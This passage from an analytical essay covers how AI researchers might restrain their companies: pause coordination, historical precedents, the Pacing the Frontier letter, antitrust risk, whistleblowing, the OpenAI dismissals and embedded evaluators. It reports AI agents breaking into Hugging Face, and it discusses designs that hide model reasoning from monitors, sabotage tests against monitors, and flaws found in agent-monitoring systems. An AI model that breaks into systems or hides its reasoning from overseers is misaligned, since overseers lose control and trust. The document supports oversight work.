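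Potential union members don't all want the same thing. DeepMind's organisers mainly oppose military uses of AI, and one told Steinhorn that American researchers seemed more worried about human extinction. Redwine told Smith that earlier technology unions needed majority support to win recognition, so they set aside the issues of military contracts and sexism and campaigned on pay and conditions. Informal groups avoid that pressure, since ten people can make a demand without winning over a thousand colleagues, but the company has no legal duty to bargain with them.

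A strike would be difficult even with wide support. Technology staff at the New York Times stopped work for about a week around the 2024 presidential election. Redwine said managers had made them spend the preceding months preparing the website for heavy traffic, and it largely stayed up during the strike. The rest of the paper's unionised staff did not join because their contracts forbade it. The strikers returned without a new offer.

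An AI company's existing models would keep running during a strike, at least for a while, but work on the next one would slow down. Researchers who wanted a pause would therefore get part of what they wanted by stopping work, provided AI agents could not continue the work without them. According to Astral Codex Ten, AI could begin to make researchers obsolete in 2027, which would leave little time for a union recognition process as slow as DeepMind's.

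## Joint restraint by researchers at rival organisations

If researchers at one AI company blocked a model through a strike, veto or petition, rival companies would still be free to build a similar one. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (July 2026) reported that the leaders of American AI companies increasingly thought development might have to slow, but that none could risk slowing down alone.

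### The cost of slowing alone

In this invented example, companies A and B each choose whether to slow down or race. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose two rival organisations, A and B, each choose whether to race or slow down. If both slow down, each gets a payoff of 3. If both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each gets more by racing whatever the other does, so both race, although both would prefer to slow down together. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If A's researchers persuade it to slow down while B keeps racing, A drops from 1 to 0 and B rises from 1 to 4. Anthropic cited this danger when it dropped its promise to pause.

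A mutual promise to slow down changes little if neither company can tell whether the other is keeping it. Suppose two companies agree to slow down for a year, and each will resume racing as soon as it catches the other cheating. A company's monthly payoff is 3 while both keep the agreement, 4 while it cheats unnoticed, and 1 while both race. Keeping the agreement all year gives each company 12 × 3 = 36. A company that cheats from the start and is caught after t months gets 4t + (12 − t), which is more than 36 only if t is greater than 8. If inspectors reliably find cheating within eight months, cheating gains a company nothing, even without a fine. Inspectors would have to be much faster if a few months' head start let a company automate its research and stay ahead for good.

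The dilemma also depends on what the companies want. If A's leaders feared a catastrophe so much that racing ahead of a cautious rival was worth only 2 to them, they would rather slow down if they were confident that B would too. If B's leaders felt the same, each company would mainly need reassurance that the other would slow down, and researchers could provide some of it by saying publicly what they believe.

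Anthropic said in June 2026 that it expected to slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, sets out the company's conditions. Several well-resourced developers in different countries would have to stop on the same terms and check that the others had stopped, and the agreement would have to specify what would start and end the pause and who would settle disputes. Felstead contrasts this with the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter, which asked every laboratory to pause large training runs for six months. The letter attracted tens of thousands of signatures, but no laboratory paused.

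### Secrecy about nuclear fission

Physicists faced a similar problem in 1939, when whoever published first would get credit for a discovery. Chemists in Berlin had just split the uranium nucleus. If each split, or fission, released more than one neutron that could split another nucleus, a chain reaction might grow fast enough to power a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist working at Columbia University, did not want German scientists to learn from a journal whether this was possible. On 2 February he wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a rival group in Paris, and raised the idea of withholding results.

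In March Szilard and his colleague Enrico Fermi found that fission did release neutrons. They sent their groups' papers to the *Physical Review* but asked the journal to hold them, although Fermi disliked secrecy. Joliot's group published the same finding in *Nature* on 18 March. At the end of the month, the physicist Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a definite proposal that all the groups delay publication. Joliot's group replied that this was reasonable but too late, because the American press had already reported similar work. On 22 April they published an estimate of 3.5 neutrons per fission, which suggested that a chain reaction was possible. By then the Americans had released their own papers. On 24 April the chemists Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the German army about a possible nuclear explosive.

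Szilard asked his rivals to risk losing credit for a discovery and could offer them nothing in return. One refusal was enough to end the effort, because the Americans gained little by withholding what the French had published.

A second attempt to hold back fission papers succeeded in 1940. That June, two physicists at Berkeley published their discovery of element 93, a step towards making plutonium, and British scientists protested. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, then led a committee of the National Research Council that persuaded American journals to send it papers on fission before printing them. If the committee thought a paper might help an enemy, it asked the author to delay publication, though no law required anyone to comply.

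Breit's committee needed fairly few editors to cooperate, and they could stop a paper even if its author was impatient. The journals also recorded when each paper arrived, so an author who waited kept his claim to the discovery. Glenn Seaborg's group submitted its discovery of plutonium in early 1941, and the *Physical Review* printed it in 1946 with the original date. In terms of the table, this reduced what authors lost by holding back. The war also helped, because Germany had occupied France and American physicists had a much stronger reason to fear German readers than in early 1939.

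But the committee restricted only publication, and the research it concealed led to the atomic bomb. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American papers on fission had disappeared, concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb, and urged Stalin to start a Soviet project.

### The pause on recombinant DNA

In the 1970s, molecular biologists paused some of their own research. They had learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it in bacteria, and some worried that a bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. In July 1974 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off experiments that gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that joined bacterial DNA to DNA from animal viruses.

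The pause lasted about seven months. Nobody enforced it, but most researchers appear to have observed it. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what should replace it. They agreed that most of the work could resume if the precautions matched the estimated risk. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and scientists would continue to defer the most dangerous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health, which funded much of the research, turned these ideas into detailed guidelines in June 1976, and laboratories that broke them could lose their grants.

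Restraint was easier for these biologists than it is for AI companies. Few laboratories could do the work, and their leaders mostly knew each other. Most laboratories depended on public funders, who could make a voluntary rule a condition of funding. Hardly anyone had money at stake, since Genentech, the first company to commercialise the new methods, was founded only in 1976. Scientists also knew when the restrictions would be reconsidered, so each was giving up months of work rather than a whole line of research. Rivals could usually detect cheating, because a biologist who secretly did a forbidden experiment had to publish it to get any credit.

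The biologists had another advantage, because most of those who wanted the pause ran their own laboratories and could stop their own experiments. Researchers at AI companies rarely have that authority. Berg wrote in 2008 that scientists in the 1970s could speak freely because most worked in public institutions, while many of their successors worked for companies.

Asilomar is therefore strong evidence that scientists can restrain themselves, but weaker evidence that they can restrain their employers. The organisers kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda. The guidelines did not bind private companies, and the National Institutes of Health relaxed them as scientists gained experience and found less danger than they had feared.

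### The Pacing the Frontier letter

AI researchers made their largest joint appeal on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), employees of competing companies warned that automated AI research might speed up progress so much that no one could understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not call for an immediate slowdown.

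The letter's request was narrow, which attracted signatories who disagreed about much else. One signatory at Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. The nonprofits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI helped organise the letter.

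The open letter had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and later reached 1,324, according to the software developer Simon Willison. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a count of signatures by company from the first evening. He also reports the companies' responses, as does Gold (2026) in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*.

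| Company | Signatures on 28 July | Share of staff | Company's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% | Supported the letter |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% | Hoped to contribute to work led by the government |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% | No immediate reply to CNN |
| Meta | Not in the count | – | Declined to comment |

The shares are rough because they rely on staff numbers from LinkedIn, and the Google row apparently uses only DeepMind's staff. By October, Korbak and colleagues reported 394 signatories at OpenAI. Mowshowitz noted that SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was absent.

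Senior people were much more likely to sign. They included Amodei and four other Anthropic co-founders, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Saachi Jain, Meta's chief scientist, and Google's head of AI safety. Their support made the letter harder to dismiss, but it makes the influence of ordinary staff harder to identify. Anthropic had called the month before for an option to slow development, so its endorsement was not a change of position. Endorsing the letter also required little of the companies, because the signatories had asked the government to act.

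John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder now at the AI company Thinking Machines, gave a better reason to think the letter mattered. He wrote that it helped to establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. If many researchers privately want to slow down but each thinks rivals would refuse, they learn otherwise from a public list of names. Schulman also wanted the companies to start designing the tools without waiting for the government.

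On 15 September OpenAI's head of global policy, Chris Lehane, said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had been working together on safety for several weeks, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks* adds that they were discussing an industry standards body, and that Altman reportedly told staff the companies should create it without relying on the US government to lead. Bloomberg's reporting, relayed by Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*, suggests that the talks covered cooperation on safety rather than a deal to slow down. The timing suggests that the letter may have helped prompt the talks, but the Hugging Face break-in gave the companies the same reason to talk. Coxon's resignation and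 Amodei's essay came later and drew much more public attention to the idea.

The US government did much less than the signatories had asked. President Trump rejected the idea of a slowdown, and the White House accord that companies signed in September concerns each company's internal controls. The government has apparently given no public sign that it has begun to build tools to pace frontier AI development as a whole.

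### The proposal to forgo designs that hide reasoning

A smaller group of researchers wanted rival companies to promise not to build models that do most of their reasoning where people can't read it. This proposal was more specific, and companies could carry it out without the government. Much of what investigators know about the Hugging Face break-in comes from the written reasoning, or chain of thought, that OpenAI's agents left behind.

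They were worried about looped transformers, which reuse their layers and so may write out less of their reasoning. The design is commercially attractive. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, a model with 100 layers that uses each of them twice may reason nearly as well as one with 200 layers, while needing less memory.

GPT-6 Astra uses this design, and its system card reports a substantial decrease in how well people can monitor its chain of thought. Part of the decrease may reflect greater ability, since a stronger model can solve more problems without writing out its reasoning. Pachocki replied to critics that Astra's depth of computation was within a factor of two of that of GPT-4, a model from 2023. The critics worried mainly about what would happen if each company looped its models a little more than its rivals did.

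Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid this change. A Wall Street Journal article, republished by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, reports that Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher at OpenAI, posted a link to the draft in an internal channel whose two dozen members included Pachocki. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal, under which companies would agree not to pursue designs that prevent people from seeing a model's reasoning. Balesni said he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and that OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it.

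The proposal gained considerable support for a document that started with researchers. Pachocki said publicly that he wanted to prevent a race towards designs that nobody could monitor. After OpenAI dismissed Balesni and two colleagues in October, its research leaders still agreed that preserving monitorability "requires an industrywide commitment, including from OpenAI". However, OpenAI had not publicly accepted the limit on designs that Balesni wanted, and it had already released Astra. No company appears to have announced such an agreement by early December.

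The dismissals also removed the person who managed the contacts between companies. Korbak and colleagues argue that a press leak about Astra's design had already damaged the work, and they deny being the source of the leak.

### What an agreement should limit

Researchers who support such an agreement disagree about its terms. Neuralese is reasoning that a model carries out in internal numbers instead of words. *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*, an online discussion, opens with a proposal that would allow any model design as long as the company could still monitor the model well enough. A company could use a model internally only if the model failed to complete difficult acts of sabotage without a monitor catching it, even after testers had trained it to try.

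One objection is that this rule would apply too late, when the model is already trained. Staff who wanted to use the model would dispute whether the testers had tried hard enough, or make a small correction and call the problem solved. A ban on certain designs would avoid these disputes. It would also cover dangers that the sabotage tests miss, since people reading a chain of thought sometimes notice behaviour that nobody thought to test for.

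Another participant thought a risky design would be easier to remove once tests had shown that it did harm. Someone replied that the evidence might not be clear for several generations of models, because the design might only make hidden reasoning improve faster from one model to the next. By then a company might depend on the design. The case for an early ban is stronger if researchers expect evidence to emerge slowly and companies to invest quickly. But a ban would require companies to give up a cheaper and more capable model before anyone had proved it dangerous, and most executives would refuse unless they were sure their rivals would do the same.

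Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (10 September 2026) is less demanding. Companies would publish their policies on such designs, let outsiders check their evidence, and regularly report each leading model's "opaque serial depth", roughly the longest chain of calculation it can perform without writing something that people can read. In the earlier example, using 100 layers twice would roughly double this depth, and using them ten times would raise it tenfold.

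Redwood also proposes a way to verify the figures without showing anyone the design. An outside evaluator could interview the company's employees, who would have a protected way to report a false figure. Researchers would then do the checking that a mutual promise needs. Companies might still resist. When Anthropic gave METR's staff employee-like access to its systems in the autumn, it told its own employees not to share information about model designs, because of the risk of leaks.

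### The antitrust question

Agreements between competitors also carry a legal risk. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, but they treat a few kinds as illegal without hearing any justification. These ordinarily include agreements between competitors to limit output, and a court could see a joint promise to stop developing or releasing models as one.

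Courts may not accept safety as a defence under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that competitive bidding would lower the quality of their work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient towards an agreement meant to prevent an AI catastrophe, but that a company's lawyers would still worry about years of litigation and damages of three times the loss.

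The legal risk of a joint pause depends heavily on its terms. Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) describes a scheme in which a developer stops certain work when its model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers hear of the failure and pause similar work, and everyone resumes only after meeting agreed safety thresholds. Felstead sees little legal risk if each company decides for itself whether to pause, and much more if the companies sign a joint agreement. Using a shared auditor who contracts separately with each company would carry a risk somewhere in between. The commitments, inspections and penalties that would make a pause hold, given the payoffs in the table, are also evidence of an agreement between competitors. A law requiring the pause would largely remove this problem, because the companies would be obeying a statute rather than conspiring.

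On 18 September, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow development. They rely mainly on executives' public support for Amodei's essay. They also cite the Pacing the Frontier letter as an early sign of coordination, Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. Signing the letter was probably lawful, because the Supreme Court has held since 1961 that the Sherman Act does not forbid competitors from jointly petitioning the government. The plaintiffs also have to show that the companies made an agreement, and praising a rival's essay may not be enough. Even so, the case gives company lawyers a reason to discourage similar letters.

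The companies disagree about whether they need new antitrust protection. Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain conversations about safety, while Altman and Lehane said that OpenAI could start work without one. The two sides may have had different conversations in mind. In 2014, federal antitrust agencies announced that competitors could normally share technical information about cyberattacks. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* points out that this does not settle whether AI companies may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases.

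Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both regulation and an antitrust exemption, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He feared they wanted to keep out new competitors. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, made a similar objection. The objection is reasonable, because a pause among the leading companies could preserve their lead if it also bound the companies behind them. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrower exemption for sharing information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal data. As NDTV Profit and Asianet Newsable describe it, the bill would protect warnings between companies but not a promise to avoid building a particular design.

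Before signing a joint commitment, companies can ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan and state whether it would sue. Stanley Woodward, who runs the department's antitrust division, has offered to meet any frontier laboratory that has a concern. A favourable review would not stop lawsuits by private plaintiffs or state attorneys general, but it would make it harder for executives who had not asked for one to reject a joint commitment on antitrust grounds. Redwood's proposal carries less risk because each company would publish its own policy and remain free to change it. That freedom also gives rivals less assurance that a company will keep to its policy when a better model is at stake.

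## Warnings to auditors, regulators and the public

A company is less likely to abandon a promise quietly if outsiders will find out, and its employees are usually the first to know. Information from inside can change a decision once it reaches someone with power over the company, such as a regulator, a large customer or a legislature. Executives who expect a leak may also drop a plan they could not defend in public, even if nobody leaks it.

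Suppose, with invented figures, that a company would gain $100 million by launching a model without fixing a known flaw, but would lose $500 million if the public learned that it had known. Fifty employees know about the flaw, and each has an independent 2 per cent chance of telling an outsider. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64 per cent, which makes the expected loss about $318 million, so the company should fix the flaw. If strict confidentiality terms cut each employee's chance to 0.2 per cent, the chance of disclosure falls to about 10 per cent and the expected loss to $48 million, so launching becomes profitable. Telling only five employees would have almost the same effect, even without those terms.

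Even information that a company agrees to release can have consequences it doesn't control, as the Hugging Face break-in shows. OpenAI had disclosed the break-in, but a report in late August by METR, the nonprofit evaluator, and Redwood Research gave outsiders a much fuller picture of its scale. OpenAI had given the evaluators access and could redact what they wrote. Jacob Coxon, then still at Anthropic, found the report shocking and resigned days later, according to the Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times. METR's president, Chris Painter, submitted testimony on the incident to the Senate on 30 September, according to METR's list of publications.

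### How employers limit disclosure

AI companies have good reasons to keep secrets. A leaked design helps competitors, and a stolen model could give criminals or a hostile government a dangerous tool. Secrets that companies share with evaluators can also leak. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key giving access to public models and had later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive.

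A confidentiality agreement forbids employees to share non-public information, including evidence of danger. Federal law protects people who disclose trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only if they do so to report or investigate a suspected breach of the law. A non-disparagement clause can forbid a former employee to call a company reckless even if she reveals no secrets. If she can lose her shares for breaking either promise, she has a large financial reason to keep it.

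Companies also review papers before researchers publish them. Reviewers can catch errors and trade secrets, but they can also delay or soften unwelcome findings. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its reviews and could hold back strategically important papers on generative AI for six months. Leak investigations work partly through fear, because an investigator searching for one source may question many people who have spoken to outsiders for legitimate reasons, and those people may stop doing so.

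### Timnit Gebru's paper

The dispute that ended Timnit Gebru's job at Google in December 2020 began with a publication review. She had written a paper with colleagues at Google and the University of Washington on the risks of large language models, including their energy use, the prejudices in their training data and their ability to produce convincing text without understanding it. Google managers asked her to withdraw the paper or remove its Google employees' names. Gebru asked who had objected and why, and said that if Google would not meet her conditions, she would agree a date to leave. Google replied that it was accepting her resignation, effective immediately, and criticised an email she had sent to colleagues.

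Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, told staff that the authors had submitted the paper only a day before their deadline and had ignored relevant work, such as research on making models more efficient. Gebru's supporters answered that Google's reviewers often approved papers at such short notice. Both complaints could be fair without explaining why Google wanted its employees' names off the paper, since academic reviewers check for missing references.

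The paper appeared in March 2021 and reached many more readers than it would have without the dispute. Sundar Pichai apologised for how Gebru's departure had led some employees to doubt their place at Google, and the company promised to change how it reviewed research and handled senior departures. Google also dismissed Margaret Mitchell, who had led the ethical AI team with Gebru, saying she had moved confidential files out of the company. Mitchell had reportedly been searching her messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Publicity forced some procedural changes, but it did not protect Mitchell, the next person to object, and there seems to be no evidence that it changed what Google built or released.

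### Exit agreements and the Right to Warn

The 2024 dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements produced a clearer concession. Daniel Kokotajlo had left the company that April. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* quotes him as saying he left because he had lost confidence that it "would behave responsibly around the time of AGI" (AI with roughly human-level general ability). The agreement he refused to sign required former employees to keep its existence secret, so each had to decide whether to sign without knowing what others had done.

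Sam Altman said he had not known that OpenAI could take back shares people already owned. Vox then published company documents, some with his signature, that gave OpenAI this power. Few cases in this field meet the test of influence so well, because the documents show what OpenAI had intended, it backed down within days of the first report, and nothing else that month gave it a reason to change its contracts. But OpenAI gave up little, and the concession concerned what people could say rather than any model.

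In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published an open letter titled *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of them signed anonymously. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate because these focus on illegal activity, while governments had not yet regulated many of the risks that worried them. They asked AI companies to accept four principles:

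1. Companies would not forbid criticism about risk, or punish it by withholding money an employee had already earned.
2. Employees could raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. Current and former employees could discuss risks publicly if they protected trade secrets.
4. Companies would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

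Companies found the fourth principle hardest to accept, because it would let an employee decide that the other channels had failed. No leading company appears to have adopted it. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns that October, and Anthropic promised in its safety policy not to use non-disparagement terms that would discourage staff from raising safety concerns publicly. Google DeepMind still had its lifelong non-disparagement terms in 2026. In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that the company's agreements discouraged staff from going to regulators. The signatories' argument about dangers that break no law shaped the legislation that California and Congress later considered.

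### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni around 1 October 2026. All three worked on safety in jobs that involved regular contact with people outside the company.

Korbak had come from Anthropic. According to the letter he wrote with colleagues, he had helped investigate why Astra-class models were harder to monitor than earlier ones, and was OpenAI's technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. Wang had led a team at Britain's AI Security Institute before helping to run OpenAI's programme on safety cases. She also coined the term "pacing", which the July open letter made popular. Balesni was a founding member of the evaluator Apollo Research. At OpenAI he studied how models come to act against their developers' intentions, and he was working on the proposal for companies to preserve monitorability. Balesni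 and Korbak had led a widely read 2025 paper on the value of monitoring a model's written reasoning, with Wang as a co-author.

On 1 September, The Information published an article on Astra's new design. Jakub Pachocki called the reporting "confused", and within weeks OpenAI told employees it was looking for the source. Its security team interviewed several employees, including the three researchers, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. According to Hindustan Times, the company suspected them of giving an outside researcher information about its model designs. Balesni said the investigators named this person as Ryan Greenblatt, whom METR had contracted to help with the Hugging Face investigation.

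Some of the three researchers had used disappearing messages to write to Greenblatt on the encrypted app Signal. A week after the phone checks, OpenAI fired the three in separate meetings, all at 2 p.m. Korbak wrote that the head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a guard then took his badge and walked him out, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

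Each researcher reported a different explanation:

| | Reason the researcher reports | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he had communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and nobody told him what he had said or done wrong |
| Balesni | Talking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking | He had permission, removed sensitive details and never shared company secrets |
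| Wang | Opening an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked; she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it within minutes |

OpenAI says the three broke clear rules. In a statement on 9 October, which Financial Express printed in full, its research leaders said a thorough investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". They denied that the company had ever dismissed anyone, including the three, for raising concerns. They promised to remain "extremely forgiving" of mistakes made in good faith, and said OpenAI normally keeps employment matters private.

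OpenAI later told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. A spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said that Wang's access to the executive's email was not itself the problem. Korbak and Balesni both said that OpenAI leaders had cited the disappearing messages, which Korbak called a basic security practice in Silicon Valley.

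The researchers published their letter on 8 October, addressed to the board's Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. They wrote that the dismissals had left colleagues "guessing where the line is". They denied being The Information's source. They had also heard rumours about a shared board memo, but said OpenAI had never raised it with them.

They asked OpenAI to keep Altman's promise of continuing, employee-like access for outside evaluators, to stop making its models harder to monitor while it relied on monitoring for safety, and to set clear rules for how staff could work with outside safety groups. They did not ask for their jobs back. A research leader told staff in a memo that the company "strongly" agreed with the recommendations. Wang replied on X that she would wait to see how that turned out.

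### What remains unproven

The public has no direct evidence that any of the three leaked anything. OpenAI has not released its findings. It alleges that the three mishandled sensitive information, a broader and vaguer charge than leaking to a journalist. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information. No written record of the reasons is public, and the researchers say they never received one.

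No one has proved that OpenAI retaliated, either. Korbak believes the company dismissed him for months of warnings about monitorability, and Balesni told followers on X that the three had put safety before OpenAI's short-term interests, as ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported. The evidence for retaliation is that all three were prominent internal critics, lost their jobs at the same hour, and received different, vague explanations from the company. But OpenAI had tolerated a lot of criticism before then. Nearly 400 employees had signed the July open letter, and Korbak had recently written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that he could say so. Pachocki had publicly expressed concern about monitorability too.

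Much of the evidence fits either account. An employer protecting a colleague's privacy would give few details, and so would one inventing a pretext. Disappearing messages protect secrets from hackers, but they also destroy records that might have shown whether the researchers broke a rule. Both accounts could be partly true, if the researchers broke rules that OpenAI would have overlooked in less troublesome employees.

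Some past disputes give outsiders a reason to be sceptical. In April 2024, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov over alleged leaks, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner later said that he had shared a planning document with outside researchers after removing what he considered sensitive, and that he was really fired for a memo warning the board about weak security. OpenAI denied this. Zvi Mowshowitz finds Aschenbrenner's account credible, and notes that the company had at least told him exactly what he had done. He suggests that OpenAI may have said less in 2026 because that explanation had made it look worse.

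Security staff also questioned other employees, and learning whether OpenAI kept any who had made similar use of Signal with outsiders could settle more than further statements would. The company could also publish the policies in force that summer without revealing personal information. The researchers say OpenAI was still writing its rules for the Hugging Face investigation while the work was under way, which is hard to reconcile with its claim that the policies were clear.

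Understanding AI points out that remaining employees face a practical problem whichever side is right. They can't rely on the company's denial of retaliation when they decide whether to speak, because a company that had retaliated would also deny it. The researchers say former colleagues are now afraid to speak. That account comes from one side of the dispute, and nobody has measured the effect, but even a justified dismissal could have caused this fear.

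### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators work inside a company for weeks or months, with access to its systems and staff, so employees can inform outsiders without leaking. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes METR describing its earlier work with Anthropic and OpenAI as informal pilots. In September 2026, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman both promised evaluators access closer to an employee's.

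OpenAI had already tried a limited form of outside review. For the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood planned to spend two days at the company but needed six, spread over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps, according to *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express. They changed the emphasis and tone of their report in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by their findings but admitted that worry about discouraging other developers from inviting evaluators had affected what they wrote and redacted.

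Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, had wanted to keep the company's intellectual property hidden from the evaluators, while Korbak had argued that METR was getting too little access. This was an ordinary disagreement about risk, but if Korbak's account is right, the question of access later led to his dismissal.

In a separate pilot from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to test the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes the terms. OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers, who used company devices that never left the building. They could read internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators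 could not independently disclose what it had removed. OpenAI said it had since patched the flaws they found in its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the repairs.

Anthropic expanded METR's access in October, giving six METR staff company hardware, desks and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessors. They could not see customer data, legally privileged documents or model architecture, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents and practices, but it can demand narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute publicly without revealing the redacted text. Redwood was not part of this arrangement.

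UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic also encouraged employees to talk to METR as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risks. This may matter more than the access to files, because an employee can tell an evaluator which files to open. But the ban on discussing architecture is a serious exception. An employee who thought a new design would hide a model's reasoning could tell METR that the model would be harder to monitor but couldn't explain why.

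These terms followed hard bargaining. As late as 5 October, both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. Anthropic disputed that this was true of all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over whole reports. By then, more than 200 researchers had signed a letter demanding that evaluators control their findings and be protected from retaliation. By 8 October, Anthropic had reportedly become more flexible. Its other evaluators have weaker rights, and those on the lowest of its three tiers need permission to publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also says that evaluators should hold no shares in a developer they assess.

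OpenAI's November agreements give each of four evaluators a narrow task. Redwood is not one of the four. METR may examine misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, including intermediate versions of the model and monitoring records. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was less than METR had proposed. METR and OpenAI have provisionally agreed on another study of the company's monitoring but have not agreed on its scope.

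Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the broadest of the new studies, in which six people will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine their developers' control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests.

| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July–August | METR at Anthropic, from October | Apollo Research at OpenAI, from November |
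|---|---|---|---|
| Team | One person from each | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Internal code and documents, under escort | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk assessors | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| What staff may tell them | Some technical staff could speak to them | Most things, but not model architecture | Approved staff may speak; OpenAI must be informed before others do so in substance |
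| Publication | Broad summary, with redactions the evaluators could not disclose | METR decides, and may dispute redactions publicly | Two reports, which may explain how redactions limit the findings |

Apollo cannot publish what it learns in conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, according to the terms Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. This unusual rule prevents Apollo from publishing gossip as fact, but it also means that a worried engineer can only point Apollo towards evidence. Her own judgement will reach the public only if OpenAI endorses it.

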